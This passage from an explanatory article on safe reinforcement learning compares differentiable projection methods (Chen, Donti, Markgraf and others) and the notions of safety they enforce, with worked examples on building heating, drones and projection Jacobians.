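# Safe reinforcement learning through differentiable projection: prior approaches and their notions of safety

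## What does it mean to put a projection inside reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that those decisions must meet, such as torque limits for a robot arm, voltage limits for a power grid, or a comfortable temperature range for an office. When a neural network proposes a decision that breaks a requirement, one common approach is to replace it with the nearest decision that meets the requirement. This replacement is called a projection. Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups put the projection inside the training process, so that the network learns with the correction already in place. Their methods share much of their geometry but define "safe" differently, so a guarantee that holds for one can be of little use in a setting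 that needs another kind of safety.

### States, actions and rewards

*Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (Chen, Donti and colleagues, 2021) studies two applications, one of which is heating an office. Every fifteen minutes a controller reads the *state*, here the temperature of the rooms, and picks an *action*, the temperature of the water that flows through the heating system. The building warms or cools, which gives the next state, and the controller receives a *reward*, a single number that scores the step. Heating demand rises in proportion to the water temperature, so the reward here is the negative of that temperature. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, written $\pi$. Here it is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$.

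According to Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), control engineers write $x$ for the state and $u$ for the action, and they minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. The papers on projection mostly follow these conventions.

A good policy has to do well over a stretch of time, so training aims at the *discounted return*,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

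where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84. As a rough rule, $\gamma$ amounts to looking $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. Chen and colleagues used 0.9 for the building, which makes about ten steps, or two and a half hours.

The *value function* $V(x)$ is the expected return from state $x$ when the controller follows a given policy. $Q(x,u)$ is the expected return if the controller first takes action $u$ in state $x$ and then follows the policy. Nobody can compute these exactly for a real building, so a second network, the *critic*, learns to estimate them from experience.

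Training then nudges the weights of the policy in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$ fastest. That direction is the *policy gradient*, and its form depends on the kind of policy. A deterministic policy gives exactly one action for each state, and its gradient follows the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)\, \nabla_u Q(x,u)\big].$$

The first factor is how the action changes with the weights, and the second is how the critic's estimate changes with the action. A stochastic policy gives a probability distribution, often a bell curve around a mean, and the controller draws its action from it. Training makes a draw more likely if it turned out better than the policy's average and less likely if it turned out worse:

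$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x,u) - V(x))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u \mid x)\big].$$

The distinction matters when actions are constrained. The mean of a bell curve can satisfy the constraints even when an action drawn from its tail does not, so Chen and colleagues require both to satisfy them.

### Penalties, clipping and projection

If the reward measures only energy use, the best policy is to switch everything off. Chen and colleagues use this case to explain why constraints matter in buildings. Their office has to stay between 21.9 °C and 25.5 °C while people are in it, so they want the policy that heats as little as this range allows, which keeps the temperature right at the limit of what the occupants will accept.

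That band is a *hard constraint*, so a policy that breaks it is unacceptable no matter how much energy it saves. Violating a *soft constraint* counts against a policy, but a large enough gain can outweigh the violation.

The simplest way to handle the band is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the room leaves it, which turns a hard constraint into a soft one. As a made-up example, suppose the room would drop to 21 °C by the next decision with the water at its minimum of 20 °C, and each extra degree of water adds 0.05 °C to the room. Water at 38 °C then keeps the room exactly at its lower limit of 21.9 °C. Now give the controller a penalty of 1 for each degree of water temperature and $c$ for each degree by which the room falls short. Cooling the water by one degree lowers the first penalty by 1 and raises the second by $0.05c$. The best choice is therefore to let the room go cold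 if $c$ is below 20 and to hold the limit if $c$ is above 20. A designer can't work out this threshold from the temperature limit alone, because it depends on how strongly this particular building responds to hot water. Squaring the shortfall, another common choice, is slightly worse. For any $c$ above about 11, the best choice leaves the room $10/c$ degrees too cold, which shrinks as $c$ grows but never reaches zero.

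Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties for requirements that are not negotiable. A penalty coefficient sets the trade-off between the objective and the constraint, and only indirectly determines the constraint level that the system reaches. In one example, searching for the coefficient that would leave a network with half its weights took seven full training runs. They also prove that sometimes no coefficient works. For example, minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$ for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, gives $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. But the weighted sum $\cos x + c \sin x$ has its minimum at one end of the interval whatever $c$ is, so minimising it either ignores the constraint or over-satisfies it and makes the objective as large as possible.

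The impossibility proof concerns penalties on the constraint function itself. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical methods that penalize only violations, as in the heating example, but those methods still need tuning. They also recommend the closely related Lagrangian method, which raises the coefficient during training while the policy violates the constraint and lowers it when there is slack. This removes much of the guesswork. Still, Chen and colleagues object that all soft penalties, including those with learned weights, encourage a policy to respect the limits without forcing it to. In reinforcement learning, the controller also usually finds out about a penalty by incurring it, so people in the office get cold while it learns.

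With *clipping* after the fact, the designer trains the network without regard for the limit and corrects its output when the system runs. If the network outputs a water temperature of 25 °C, clipping raises it to 38 °C, and the room stays warm. Because training took no account of this correction, the network has learned a good plan for an empty building, and clipping adjusts that plan one step at a time. Chen and colleagues warn that this can hurt performance, though it does enforce the limit.

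The remaining option is to keep the correction during training, so that the network learns from what the corrected actions achieve. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. Projection in the environment treats the correction as an unknown part of the environment. If the network outputs 25 °C and the correction raises it to 38 °C, the building behaves as it does at 38 °C, and the critic gradually learns this pattern. Projection in the policy makes the correction the last layer of the network, a *projection layer*, and the policy gradient passes through it back to the weights. Chen and colleagues are referring to this second version when they describe their constraints as visible to the network during learning.

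In both versions, requests for 25 °C and 30 °C become 38 °C, so they have the same consequences and the learner cannot tell which was closer to being right. Markgraf and colleagues call this problem *action aliasing*.

### The nearest safe action

Call the network's proposal the *raw action* $\hat u$, and let the *safe action set* $C$ contain every action that satisfies the chosen constraint in the current state. The *projected action* is the member of $C$ closest to the raw action:

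$$P_C(\hat u) = \underset{u \in C}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u - \hat u \rVert^2 .$$

The notation "argmin" means the point at which the minimum occurs, and the double bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. The square and the factor of one half do not affect which point is nearest, but they make the derivative simply $u - \hat u$. If the raw action is already safe, its distance to $C$ is zero and the projection does not change it. An unsafe action is moved to the edge of the set, which is why *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the name "boundary projection".

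For this to define a policy there has to be one nearest point, and convexity secures that. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Suppose that two different points $u_1$ and $u_2$ of a convex set were both nearest to $\hat u$, at distance $d$. Their midpoint $m$ also belongs to the set, and a line of algebra gives

$$\lVert m - \hat u \rVert^2 = d^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert u_1 - u_2 \rVert^2 ,$$

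which is less than $d^2$. So the midpoint is closer than the two supposedly nearest points, a contradiction. Existence needs two milder conditions: the set must contain its own boundary, and it must contain something. When no action satisfies the constraints the problem is *infeasible*, and there is no projected action at all.

Without convexity, there can be more than one nearest safe action. The chapter *Geometric problems* in Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization* gives the example of a square's outline, which has four points equally near the centre. The chapter also states that a closed set must be convex if every possible starting point has a unique nearest point in the set. For a robot heading straight for a pillar, swerving left and swerving right may be equally close to its raw action, and a tiny change in that action would flip the choice. Markgraf and colleagues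 therefore assume a convex safe action set. They call the assumption mild because engineers commonly work with a convex region inside the true safe set anyway. This describes practice fairly, although the convex region can exclude safe actions, such as every swerve to the right.

The shape of the set determines how hard the projection is to compute. The lecture notes *The Gradient Projection Algorithm* show that if each component of the action has its own lower and upper bound, the projection clips each component separately. Clipping the water temperature to 38 °C is therefore the same operation as projecting it, and the two approaches in that example differ only in whether training takes the correction into account.

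The geometry starts to matter when a constraint ties components together. Say two heating circuits share a boiler that can deliver 10 units, and the network asks for 8 and 6. Each request is fine on its own, so clipping them one at a time changes nothing, but together they exceed the limit by 4. For a single linear constraint $a^\top u \le b$ the projection of a violating action has an exact formula,

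$$P_C(\hat u) = \hat u + \frac{b - a^\top \hat u}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\, a ,$$

and with $a = (1,1)$ and $b = 10$ it takes 2 units from each circuit, which leaves 6 and 4. With several linear constraints at once there is usually no such formula, and a computer has to solve a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program at every step.

Both routes are in current use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) reduces its safety condition to one linear inequality in the action so that it can use a closed formula. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows any convex set that depends on the state and computes the projection with a differentiable optimisation layer.

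### The grouping of 2021

The comparison among the early methods comes from a short passage in the related-work section of Chen and colleagues' paper. They cover several families of safe reinforcement learning, including methods that assume smooth dynamics and methods based on formal verification. They note that the notion of "safety" varies between settings, but that several of the methods use some form of differentiable projection. They name three of these and list their own method alongside them.

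Despite the resemblance, the methods do not all project the same thing. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) projects the policy itself. After each training step that improves the reward, it moves the policy to the nearest one that keeps an average cost under a limit. After training, the controller carries out whatever the policy outputs, with no further correction. "Differentiable projection" describes this method only loosely, because the projection is a step of the training update and no gradient has to pass back through it.

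*Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) projects a single action, in every state the system visits, onto a set of actions that keep the system heading for its equilibrium. Pham and colleagues (2018), working on robot motion, also project a single action, but onto the robot's operating limits. They update the network from both the raw and the projected action.

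Chen and colleagues project a whole plan. In the building, each point in their safe set is a sequence of twelve water temperatures covering the next three hours. The controller applies the first temperature and makes a new plan fifteen minutes later.

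## What do different authors mean by "safe"?

Definitions of safety differ in what they bound, whether the bound holds during training, and how much the designer must know about the system beforehand. Below, the subscript $t$ marks the time step, and $c(x,u) \ge 0$ is a cost for something undesirable, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

### A limit on average cost

Researchers in reinforcement learning most often limit an average. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, build their survey around this form. It adds one or more cost functions to the usual states, actions and rewards, which gives a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A policy $\pi$ counts as safe if

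$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(x_t,u_t)\Big] \le d .$$

This is the *cumulative-cost constraint*. The expectation averages over starting states, system noise and the policy's random draws, so $d$ limits the policy's average cumulative cost, and a single run can exceed it.

A policy that causes an accident of cost 1 in 5% of its runs has an expected cost of at most 0.05. This is below a limit of 0.1, so training will allow more accidents if that increases reward. For example, if a fast route earns a reward of 10 but always ends in an accident, and a slow route earns 5 and never does, then without discounting the best policy under the limit takes the fast route in one run out of ten, for an average reward of 5.5. A deterministic policy can only take the slow route and earn 5. This illustrates a theorem that Altman proved in 1999, which says that finite problems of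 this kind have an optimal policy that needs no memory but may have to randomise.

Donti and colleagues count this randomness among the complications of CMDPs. Another is that the constraint may hold for only some states. If one starting state in twenty always leads to an accident and the others never do, the average is again 0.05.

Discounting loosens the limit further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 230 adds only $0.99^{230} \approx 0.099$ to the sum, so a policy that crashes at that step in every run still meets the limit of 0.1. Kushwaha and colleagues describe $J_c$, for a cost of 1 on failure, as "essentially" the discounted probability of failure, which can be very different from the actual probability over long runs.

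In return, this notion requires little prior knowledge. The designer chooses the cost and the limit, and the learner finds out about the cost and the system by observing them. However, Donti and colleagues point out that such methods guarantee the constraint only once training is over. Kushwaha and colleagues agree that safety at every intermediate stage is much harder, and say that it typically requires extra assumptions, such as well-behaved dynamics or a safe policy to start from.

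Limiting the average cost to $d=0$ does control every run. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) prove that the expected cumulative cost from a state is zero exactly when the policy never violates the constraint from there on. No term in the sum is negative and every term has a positive weight, so the average can be zero only if every cost is zero, except perhaps in runs of total probability zero. They also note that users of CMDPs usually choose a limit above zero, which does not fit a requirement like "never collide". Even with $d=0$, a learner that estimates the average from a thousand accident-free runs can't distinguish a true zero from an accident rate of one in ten thousand.

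### Limits at every step

A *per-step constraint* leaves no room for averaging. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the form

$$h(x_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0,$$

where $h$ is a function that is positive exactly in the unsafe states. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write $g(x_t,u_t) \le 0$, which covers limits on actions as well.

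How much the designer must know depends on whether the limit applies to the action or the state. A torque limit for a robot arm restricts the action itself, so the designer only needs the number from the motor's data sheet. A drone that must stay between two altitudes has a limit on its state, so the designer also has to predict where an action will take it. If $f$ is the model that predicts the next state, the safe action set is $\{u : h(f(x,u)) \le 0\}$, and the guarantee is only as accurate as $f$. When the prediction is right, the limit holds from the first step of training, because the correction doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

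A per-step constraint implies a cumulative one. If only violations have nonzero cost and there are none, then $J_c = 0$. More generally, if the cost at each step is at most $\xi$, the discounted total is at most $\xi/(1-\gamma)$. The converse is false, because the policy that has an accident in 5% of runs can satisfy the cumulative constraint while violating the per-step one.

Chen and colleagues apply limits to a whole plan. With a planning horizon of $T$ steps, a plan $(u_k,\dots,u_{k+T-1})$ made at step $k$ belongs to their safe set if

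$$u_i \in U_i \ \text{ and } \ x_i \in X_i \quad \text{at every step } i \text{ of the plan},$$

where $U_i$ and $X_i$ contain the allowed actions and states. The model supplies the states through $x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i,w_i)$, in which $w_i$ is a disturbance such as the weather. In practice they replace $f$ with an approximate model and the future disturbances with forecasts, so the constraint applies to a prediction. Robust control would guard against the worst disturbance in some range. Chen and colleagues instead assume that a usable forecast exists and plan again at every step, and they observed that forecast errors had limited effect in their two applications.

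A plan that respects the limits for twelve steps also respects them for one, but it may violate them at the thirteenth. For example, a drone flying over the sea must not let its battery charge fall below zero. With a twelve-step horizon, it may keep flying away from land as long as it has enough charge for twelve more steps. If the nearest charger is twenty steps away when the drone has only that much charge left, the next projection problem is infeasible, even though every earlier plan respected the limits.

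*Forward invariance* rules this out. A set of states $S$ has the property if

$$\text{for every } x \in S \text{ there is an allowed action } u \text{ with } f(x,u) \in S .$$

For the drone, one such set contains every state with enough charge to reach the nearest charger. From any of these states, the drone can fly one step towards the charger and still have enough charge for the rest of the way. The larger set of all states with charge above zero lacks this property. Ganai and colleagues make a related distinction between the safe set, which contains the states that are not violations now, and a policy's feasible set, which contains the states from which that policy will never reach a violation.

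If a system starts in a forward-invariant set that lies inside the limits, some policy can respect the limits forever. The converse also holds in a system without randomness, because if a policy respects the limits forever, the states along its path form a forward-invariant set. So forward invariance guarantees no more than a per-step constraint that holds for all time, but it gives the controller a condition it can check from the current state and action. The designer has to supply the set as well as the model, and such a set is hard to find for a general nonlinear system.

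### Limits with a probability attached

Real systems have noise, and then the question is how many runs stay within the limits. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require

$$\mathbb{P}\big(x_t \in S \text{ for all } t = 0,\dots,T\big) \ge 1 - \delta ,$$

where $S$ is now simply the set of safe states and $T$ the length of the run. This is a *joint chance constraint*, because it covers all the steps together. A probability for each step separately is far weaker. If a drone leaves its corridor with probability 0.1% at each step, independently of the other steps, it will do so at some point in 63% of runs of a thousand steps.

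With $\delta = 0$, the constraint holds *almost surely*, or with probability one. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, notes that only probabilistic guarantees are possible when the disturbances have no upper bound. If gusts follow a bell curve, a gust strong enough to overpower the motors is always possible. Guaranteeing safety in every run therefore requires assuming a maximum gust strength.

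The probability of failure obeys a recursion much like the one for ordinary value functions. Ganai and colleagues write $\phi(x)$ for the probability that the policy sooner or later reaches an unsafe state from $x$, and show that

$$\phi(x) = \max\big\{ \mathbf{1}[x \text{ unsafe}],\; \mathbb{E}\,\phi(x') \big\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A critic can learn $\phi$ from experience in the same way as it learns expected reward.

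A limit on cumulative cost can enforce a chance constraint. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number below $\delta$ also keeps the probability below $\delta$. However, a policy can satisfy the chance constraint without meeting this cost limit. Suppose a drone leaves its corridor in 1% of runs and spends 50 steps outside each time. Its failure probability is 0.01, well within a limit of 0.05, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, ten times that limit.

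Mestres and colleagues worked out what discounting does to this argument. They allow an average cost of $\delta/(T+1)$ per step, which gives the intended failure probability $\delta$ if $\gamma = 1$. For smaller $\gamma$ the bound on the failure probability grows by the factor

$$\kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{(T+1)(1-\gamma)\gamma^{T}} .$$

In runs of 100 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor is about 1.7, so a 5% target guarantees only 8.6%. A designer can restore the 5% by dividing the allowed cost by the same factor, which makes the policy more cautious. Discounting nevertheless worked better in their experiments, which ran policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone.

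Their guarantee also involves a second probability, because training estimates costs from a limited number of runs and an unlucky sample can make an unsafe update look safe. If the initial policy is safe, their theorem keeps the constraint satisfied to within a small margin after each of $K$ updates with probability at least $1 - K\bar\delta$, where $\bar\delta$ shrinks as they collect more runs per update. With a thousand updates and $\bar\delta = 10^{-5}$, that probability is at least 99%. Even when every update stays within the margin, each resulting policy may still fail in 5% of its runs or slightly more if $\delta = 0.05$. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their robot experiments do not meet all the assumptions of the theorem.

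Some authors apply the probability to the total cost. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold. This can distinguish policies with the same average cost. Suppose one policy has a cost of 0.1 in every run, and another has a cost of 10 in 1% of runs and zero in the rest. Both average 0.1, but with a threshold of 1 and an allowed probability of 0.5%, only the first is safe. Another option is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst runs. Over the worst 5%, it is 0.1 for the first policy and 2 for the second. *SteinGate* (2026) transforms the total cost with a function that the designer can shape to emphasise high-cost runs.

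The extra precision makes the problem harder. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* explains that the set of acceptable policies is generally not convex, so a projection onto it could have several answers. Small modelling errors can also matter a great deal. If a policy's cost in every run rises from 0.99 to 1.01, its probability of exceeding a threshold of 1 goes from 0 to 1.

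### Stability

In control theory, a safe system is often one that settles down. Donti and colleagues define *stability* as convergence of the state to an equilibrium, by convention $x = 0$. To prove it they use a *Lyapunov function* $V$, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path of the system:

$$\dot V(x(t)) \le -\alpha V(x(t)), \qquad \alpha > 0 .$$

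The dot stands for the rate of change over time. It follows that $V(x(t)) \le e^{-\alpha t} V(x(0))$, so $V$ shrinks at least exponentially.

The guarantee concerns $V$, which usually combines several components of the state, and one component can get worse while $V$ falls. Say a drone's height $y$ above its target obeys $\ddot y + 2\dot y + 10y = 0$. If it starts at rest one metre too high, then

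$$y(t) = e^{-t}\big(\cos 3t + \tfrac13 \sin 3t\big),$$

with $y$ in metres and $t$ in seconds. The system is stable, and a quadratic Lyapunov function proves it. But after about one second the drone is 35 cm below its target. If there is a table 20 cm below the target, the drone hits it on the way to a stable hover. Starting from half a metre, it would dip by 18 cm and miss the table.

Stability does imply limits of a particular shape. Because $V$ never rises, the set of states with $V(x) \le v$ is forward invariant for any number $v$. If such a set contains the starting state and lies inside the required limits, the stability proof also shows that the system stays within those limits. But the designer of the controller doesn't choose the set's shape, which may not match the limits imposed by an object such as a table.

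A system can also stay within its limits without ever settling. For example, an office whose temperature swings between 22 °C and 25 °C all day stays within the band of 21.9 °C to 25.5 °C from the heating example.

Donti and colleagues' guarantee holds both during and after training. It requires a Lyapunov function and a bound on everything the model leaves out. In their main example, the disturbance $w$ can take any value satisfying $\lVert w \rVert \le \lVert Cx + Du \rVert$ for known matrices $C$ and $D$. This bound is zero at the equilibrium with no control action, so it excludes a steady wind that keeps pushing a drone away from its target.

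### Smoothness and rules

Two further notions usually come with other enforcement methods than a projection. One lets the learner explore only where measurements and a smoothness assumption together certify that it is safe. If $h$ cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of distance, a measurement at $x_i$ certifies every state $x$ with

$$h(x_i) + L\lVert x - x_i \rVert \le 0 .$$

Suppose a rover must avoid slopes above 20° and measures 10° where it stands. If the slope changes by at most $L = 2°$ per metre, everything within five metres is safe, and each new measurement enlarges the known safe region. This guarantee holds during training, provided that the rover starts somewhere safe and $L$ is correct. Many authors replace the fixed $L$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown smooth function, and the guarantee then holds with high probability.

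Donti and colleagues concede that this framework is in theory more general than theirs, because it doesn't need their strict bounds on disturbances. However, their bounds allow for sudden jumps in the dynamics. Their convex projection also requires computation that grows only polynomially with the number of state and action variables, while the computation for a Gaussian process grows exponentially.

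A learner may be unable to leave a state that was certified as safe, as when a rover rolls down a slope it can't climb. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) therefore require that the learner be able to return to its initial safe state.

The other notion expresses safety as rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time. Krasowski uses rules of the form

$$\mathbf{G}(\neg \Phi),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every future step", $\neg$ means "not", and $\Phi$ describes a situation that should never occur. If $\Phi$ is "the system is in an unsafe state", this is an ordinary per-step constraint. But $\Phi$ can also describe a sequence of events. A rule such as "avoid this region unless a certain signal has come" cannot be checked from the current position alone. Kushwaha and colleagues explain the usual remedy, which is to add a component to the state that records how much of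 the rule's condition has already come true.

The designer needs a model of the system and its surroundings, and must also turn the rule into a formula, which Krasowski describes as often tedious. A formula that is too cautious leaves only trivially safe actions, such as standing still at an intersection. In earlier work of this kind, a conservative rule for intersections noticeably reduced how often a car reached its destination. For ships, Krasowski and Althoff formalised the collision-avoidance rules and checked them against about 500 recorded encounters, where compliance was plausibly high. Their later controller follows the rules in training and in use, and has an emergency manoeuvre for encounters in which the other ship breaks them. When the actions form a finite list of manoeuvres, a controller can exclude the forbidden ones and doesn't need to find the nearest safe action.

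### How surveys sort the field

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven constraint formulations and examine which can be converted into others. One formulation *transforms* into another if the second can always be made to accept exactly the same policies as the first. The second is a *conservative approximation* of the first if it accepts only some of those policies. For example, a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps conservatively approximates a joint chance constraint.

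Their main conversion turns a cumulative limit into a per-step one by keeping a running budget. Let $\xi$ be the total allowed cost, and define

$$\eta_0 = \xi, \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c(x_t,u_t)}{\gamma} .$$

The discounted total cost stays within the budget $\xi$ exactly when $c(x_t,u_t) \le \eta_t$ at every step, where $\eta_t$ is the remaining budget. With $\xi = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a first cost of 0.4 leaves 0.6, which becomes about 0.67 at the next step because later costs count for less. An almost-sure limit on the cumulative cost therefore becomes an almost-sure limit at each step, and the controller can include the remaining budget in its state.

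The conversion has limited practical use for the cumulative-cost constraint, which limits an average. Wachi and colleagues set the limit at each step to the *expected* remaining budget. This depends on the policy being evaluated, so a designer can't specify it in advance and a controller can't observe it during a run. Fixed limits on the same cost can't replace it. In a two-step task with a total allowance of 1 and no discounting, fixed limits loose enough to permit a cost of 1 at either step also permit a run that incurs 1 at both, which exceeds the allowance. The result shows that per-step formulations are more general in theory, but it doesn't let anyone replace an average-cost method with a per-step method.

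The surveys also disagree about which constraints are harder to handle. Wachi and colleagues call per-step constraints easier than cumulative ones, in theory and in practice, while Kushwaha and colleagues call them significantly harder. Both can be right, depending on what the designer knows. If the designer has a model that predicts the next state, checking one step is easier than estimating a long sum. Without a model, a learner can estimate an average by trial and error, but it would have to break a per-step limit to discover it, and that limit must never be broken.

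A table in Wachi and colleagues' survey records when each algorithm's safety guarantee applies. Of the 18 algorithms for learning online under a cumulative-cost constraint, 12 have no theoretical safety guarantee, and only one has a guarantee that covers training. Of the eight for almost-sure per-step limits that stay fixed over time, seven have guarantees both during and after training. The 12 without a guarantee include Yang and colleagues' policy projection and its 2017 predecessor, Constrained Policy Optimization. Kushwaha and colleagues' survey, however, says that Constrained Policy Optimization keeps each update close to the limit. The theorem it cites allows an overshoot proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$, so the two surveys differ mainly on whether such a loose bound counts as a guarantee.

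The same table lists Pham and colleagues' method for robots under per-step limits on the *expected* cost, with a guarantee for both periods. This understates how strict the method is, because projecting onto the robot's operating limits restricts every action, not just the average one.

Authors even disagree on what "hard" and "soft" mean. Kushwaha and colleagues say that a CMDP treats costs as hard constraints, because more reward can't justify exceeding the limit. Krasowski sorts the field into soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees, and classifies CMDP methods as soft because a single run may exceed the limit. Schoellig and colleagues also list CMDP constraints as soft. Readers therefore have to check whether a paper's "hard constraint" applies to an average or to every run.

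Schoellig and colleagues classify methods by what the designer must know and what guarantee follows. Model-free reinforcement learning needs little more than a reward function and a definition of states and actions, and its guarantee is "none intrinsic". Methods that assume locally linear dynamics and bound the error of the fitted model can guarantee stability and constraint satisfaction in the worst case. Methods based on Gaussian processes need a noise model and suitable prior assumptions, and mostly give probabilistic guarantees. This classification suits projection methods because it shows that a projection's guarantee comes from what the designer knows, not from the network.

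Wachi and colleagues' seven formulations don't include stability or planning horizons, though they mention that Lyapunov functions are related to almost-sure per-step limits. The Lyapunov condition $\dot V \le -\alpha V$ restricts the action at the current moment, just as a torque limit does, so a controller can enforce either one by projecting the action. The cumulative-cost constraint doesn't restrict any single action, so Yang and colleagues had to project the policy instead. The table compares these notions of safety.

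| Notion | Formula | Scope | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative-cost constraint | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t c(x_t,u_t)] \le d$ | Average over runs; usually only after training | A cost signal and a limit; no model |
| Per-step constraint | $g(x_t,u_t) \le 0$ for all $t$ | Every step; during and after training | The limit, plus a one-step model if it concerns the next state |
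| Planning horizon | $x_i \in X_i,\ u_i \in U_i$ for the next $T$ steps | Predicted states and actions; during and after training | A model and forecasts of disturbances |
| Forward invariance | For every $x \in S$, some $u$ gives $f(x,u) \in S$ | All future steps; during and after training | A model, the set $S$ and a bound on disturbances |
| Stability | $x(t) \to 0$, proved by $\dot V \le -\alpha V$ | Long-run behaviour; during and after training | A Lyapunov function and bounds on disturbances and model error |
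| Joint chance constraint | $\mathbb{P}(x_t \in S \text{ for } t = 0,\dots,T) \ge 1-\delta$ | Share of runs; timing depends on the method | A model of the noise, or many sample runs |
| Almost-sure constraint | The same with $\delta = 0$ | Every run, up to probability zero; timing depends on the method | Usually a model and a bound on disturbances |
| Smoothness certificate | $h(x_i) + L\lVert x - x_i\rVert \le 0$ | States near measured ones; during and after training | The constant $L$ and a safe start |
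| Temporal-logic rule | $\mathbf{G}(\neg\Phi)$ | Whole sequences of events; during and after training if a model is available | A formal rule and a model of the system and its surroundings |

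## How can a network learn through a projection?

A projection layer has two jobs, as Chen and colleagues explain. In the *forward pass* it takes the raw action $\hat u$ and computes the projected action $u^\star$. In the *backward pass* it works out how $u^\star$ would change if $\hat u$ changed slightly, which the training algorithm needs in order to adjust the network's weights. For a deterministic policy, the policy gradient gains one factor:

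$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \hat u \,\Big(\frac{\partial u^\star}{\partial \hat u}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_u Q(x,u^\star)\Big].$$

Standard software computes the outer two factors. The middle one is the *Jacobian* of the projection, a table of how much each component of the projected action changes with each component of the raw action. It is harder to compute because the forward pass usually solves an optimisation problem, so there is no formula to differentiate.

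### One linear constraint

A single linear constraint $\eta^\top u \le \zeta$, such as the shared boiler's limit in the heating example, does have a formula. The shortest way back to the boundary is perpendicular to it, so a violating action moves to $u^\star = \hat u - \lambda\eta$, and setting $\eta^\top u^\star = \zeta$ gives $\lambda = (\eta^\top\hat u - \zeta)/\eta^\top\eta$. For a safe action $\lambda$ is zero. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z,0)$, a standard building block of neural networks, covers both cases:

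$$u^\star = \hat u - \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\eta^\top \hat u - \zeta}{\eta^\top \eta}\right)\eta .$$

Donti and colleagues use this form for systems in which their stability condition reduces to one linear inequality.

Take $\hat u = (2,1)$ and the constraint $u_1 + u_2 \le 2$, so that $\eta = (1,1)$ and $\zeta = 2$. The raw action exceeds the limit by 1, and $\eta^\top\eta = 2$, so $\lambda = 0.5$ and the projected action is $(1.5, 0.5)$. As long as the raw action violates the constraint, the Jacobian is

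$$\frac{\partial u^\star}{\partial \hat u} = I - \frac{\eta\eta^\top}{\eta^\top\eta} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Raising the first raw component by 0.1 confirms the first column, since $(2.1, 1)$ projects to $(1.55, 0.45)$. Raising both components by 0.1 gives $(2.1, 1.1)$, which still projects to $(1.5, 0.5)$. If the critic's gradient is $(1,0)$, the layer therefore passes $(0.5,-0.5)$ back to the network. A gradient of $(1,1)$ becomes zero, which can hinder training.

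Inside the safe set the projection changes nothing, so the Jacobian there is the identity matrix. At the boundary the Jacobian jumps, although the projected action changes continuously. From $\hat u = (1,1)$, raising the first component by 0.1 moves the projected action to $(1.05, 0.95)$, while lowering it by 0.1 moves it to $(0.9, 1)$. The rates of change on the two sides are $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(1,0)$, so there is no single derivative at that point. ReLU has the same kind of kink at zero, where software picks a value for the derivative. Such points are also rare. Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, prove for a broad class of optimisation layers that the derivative exists except on a set of inputs with zero volume.

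### Several linear constraints

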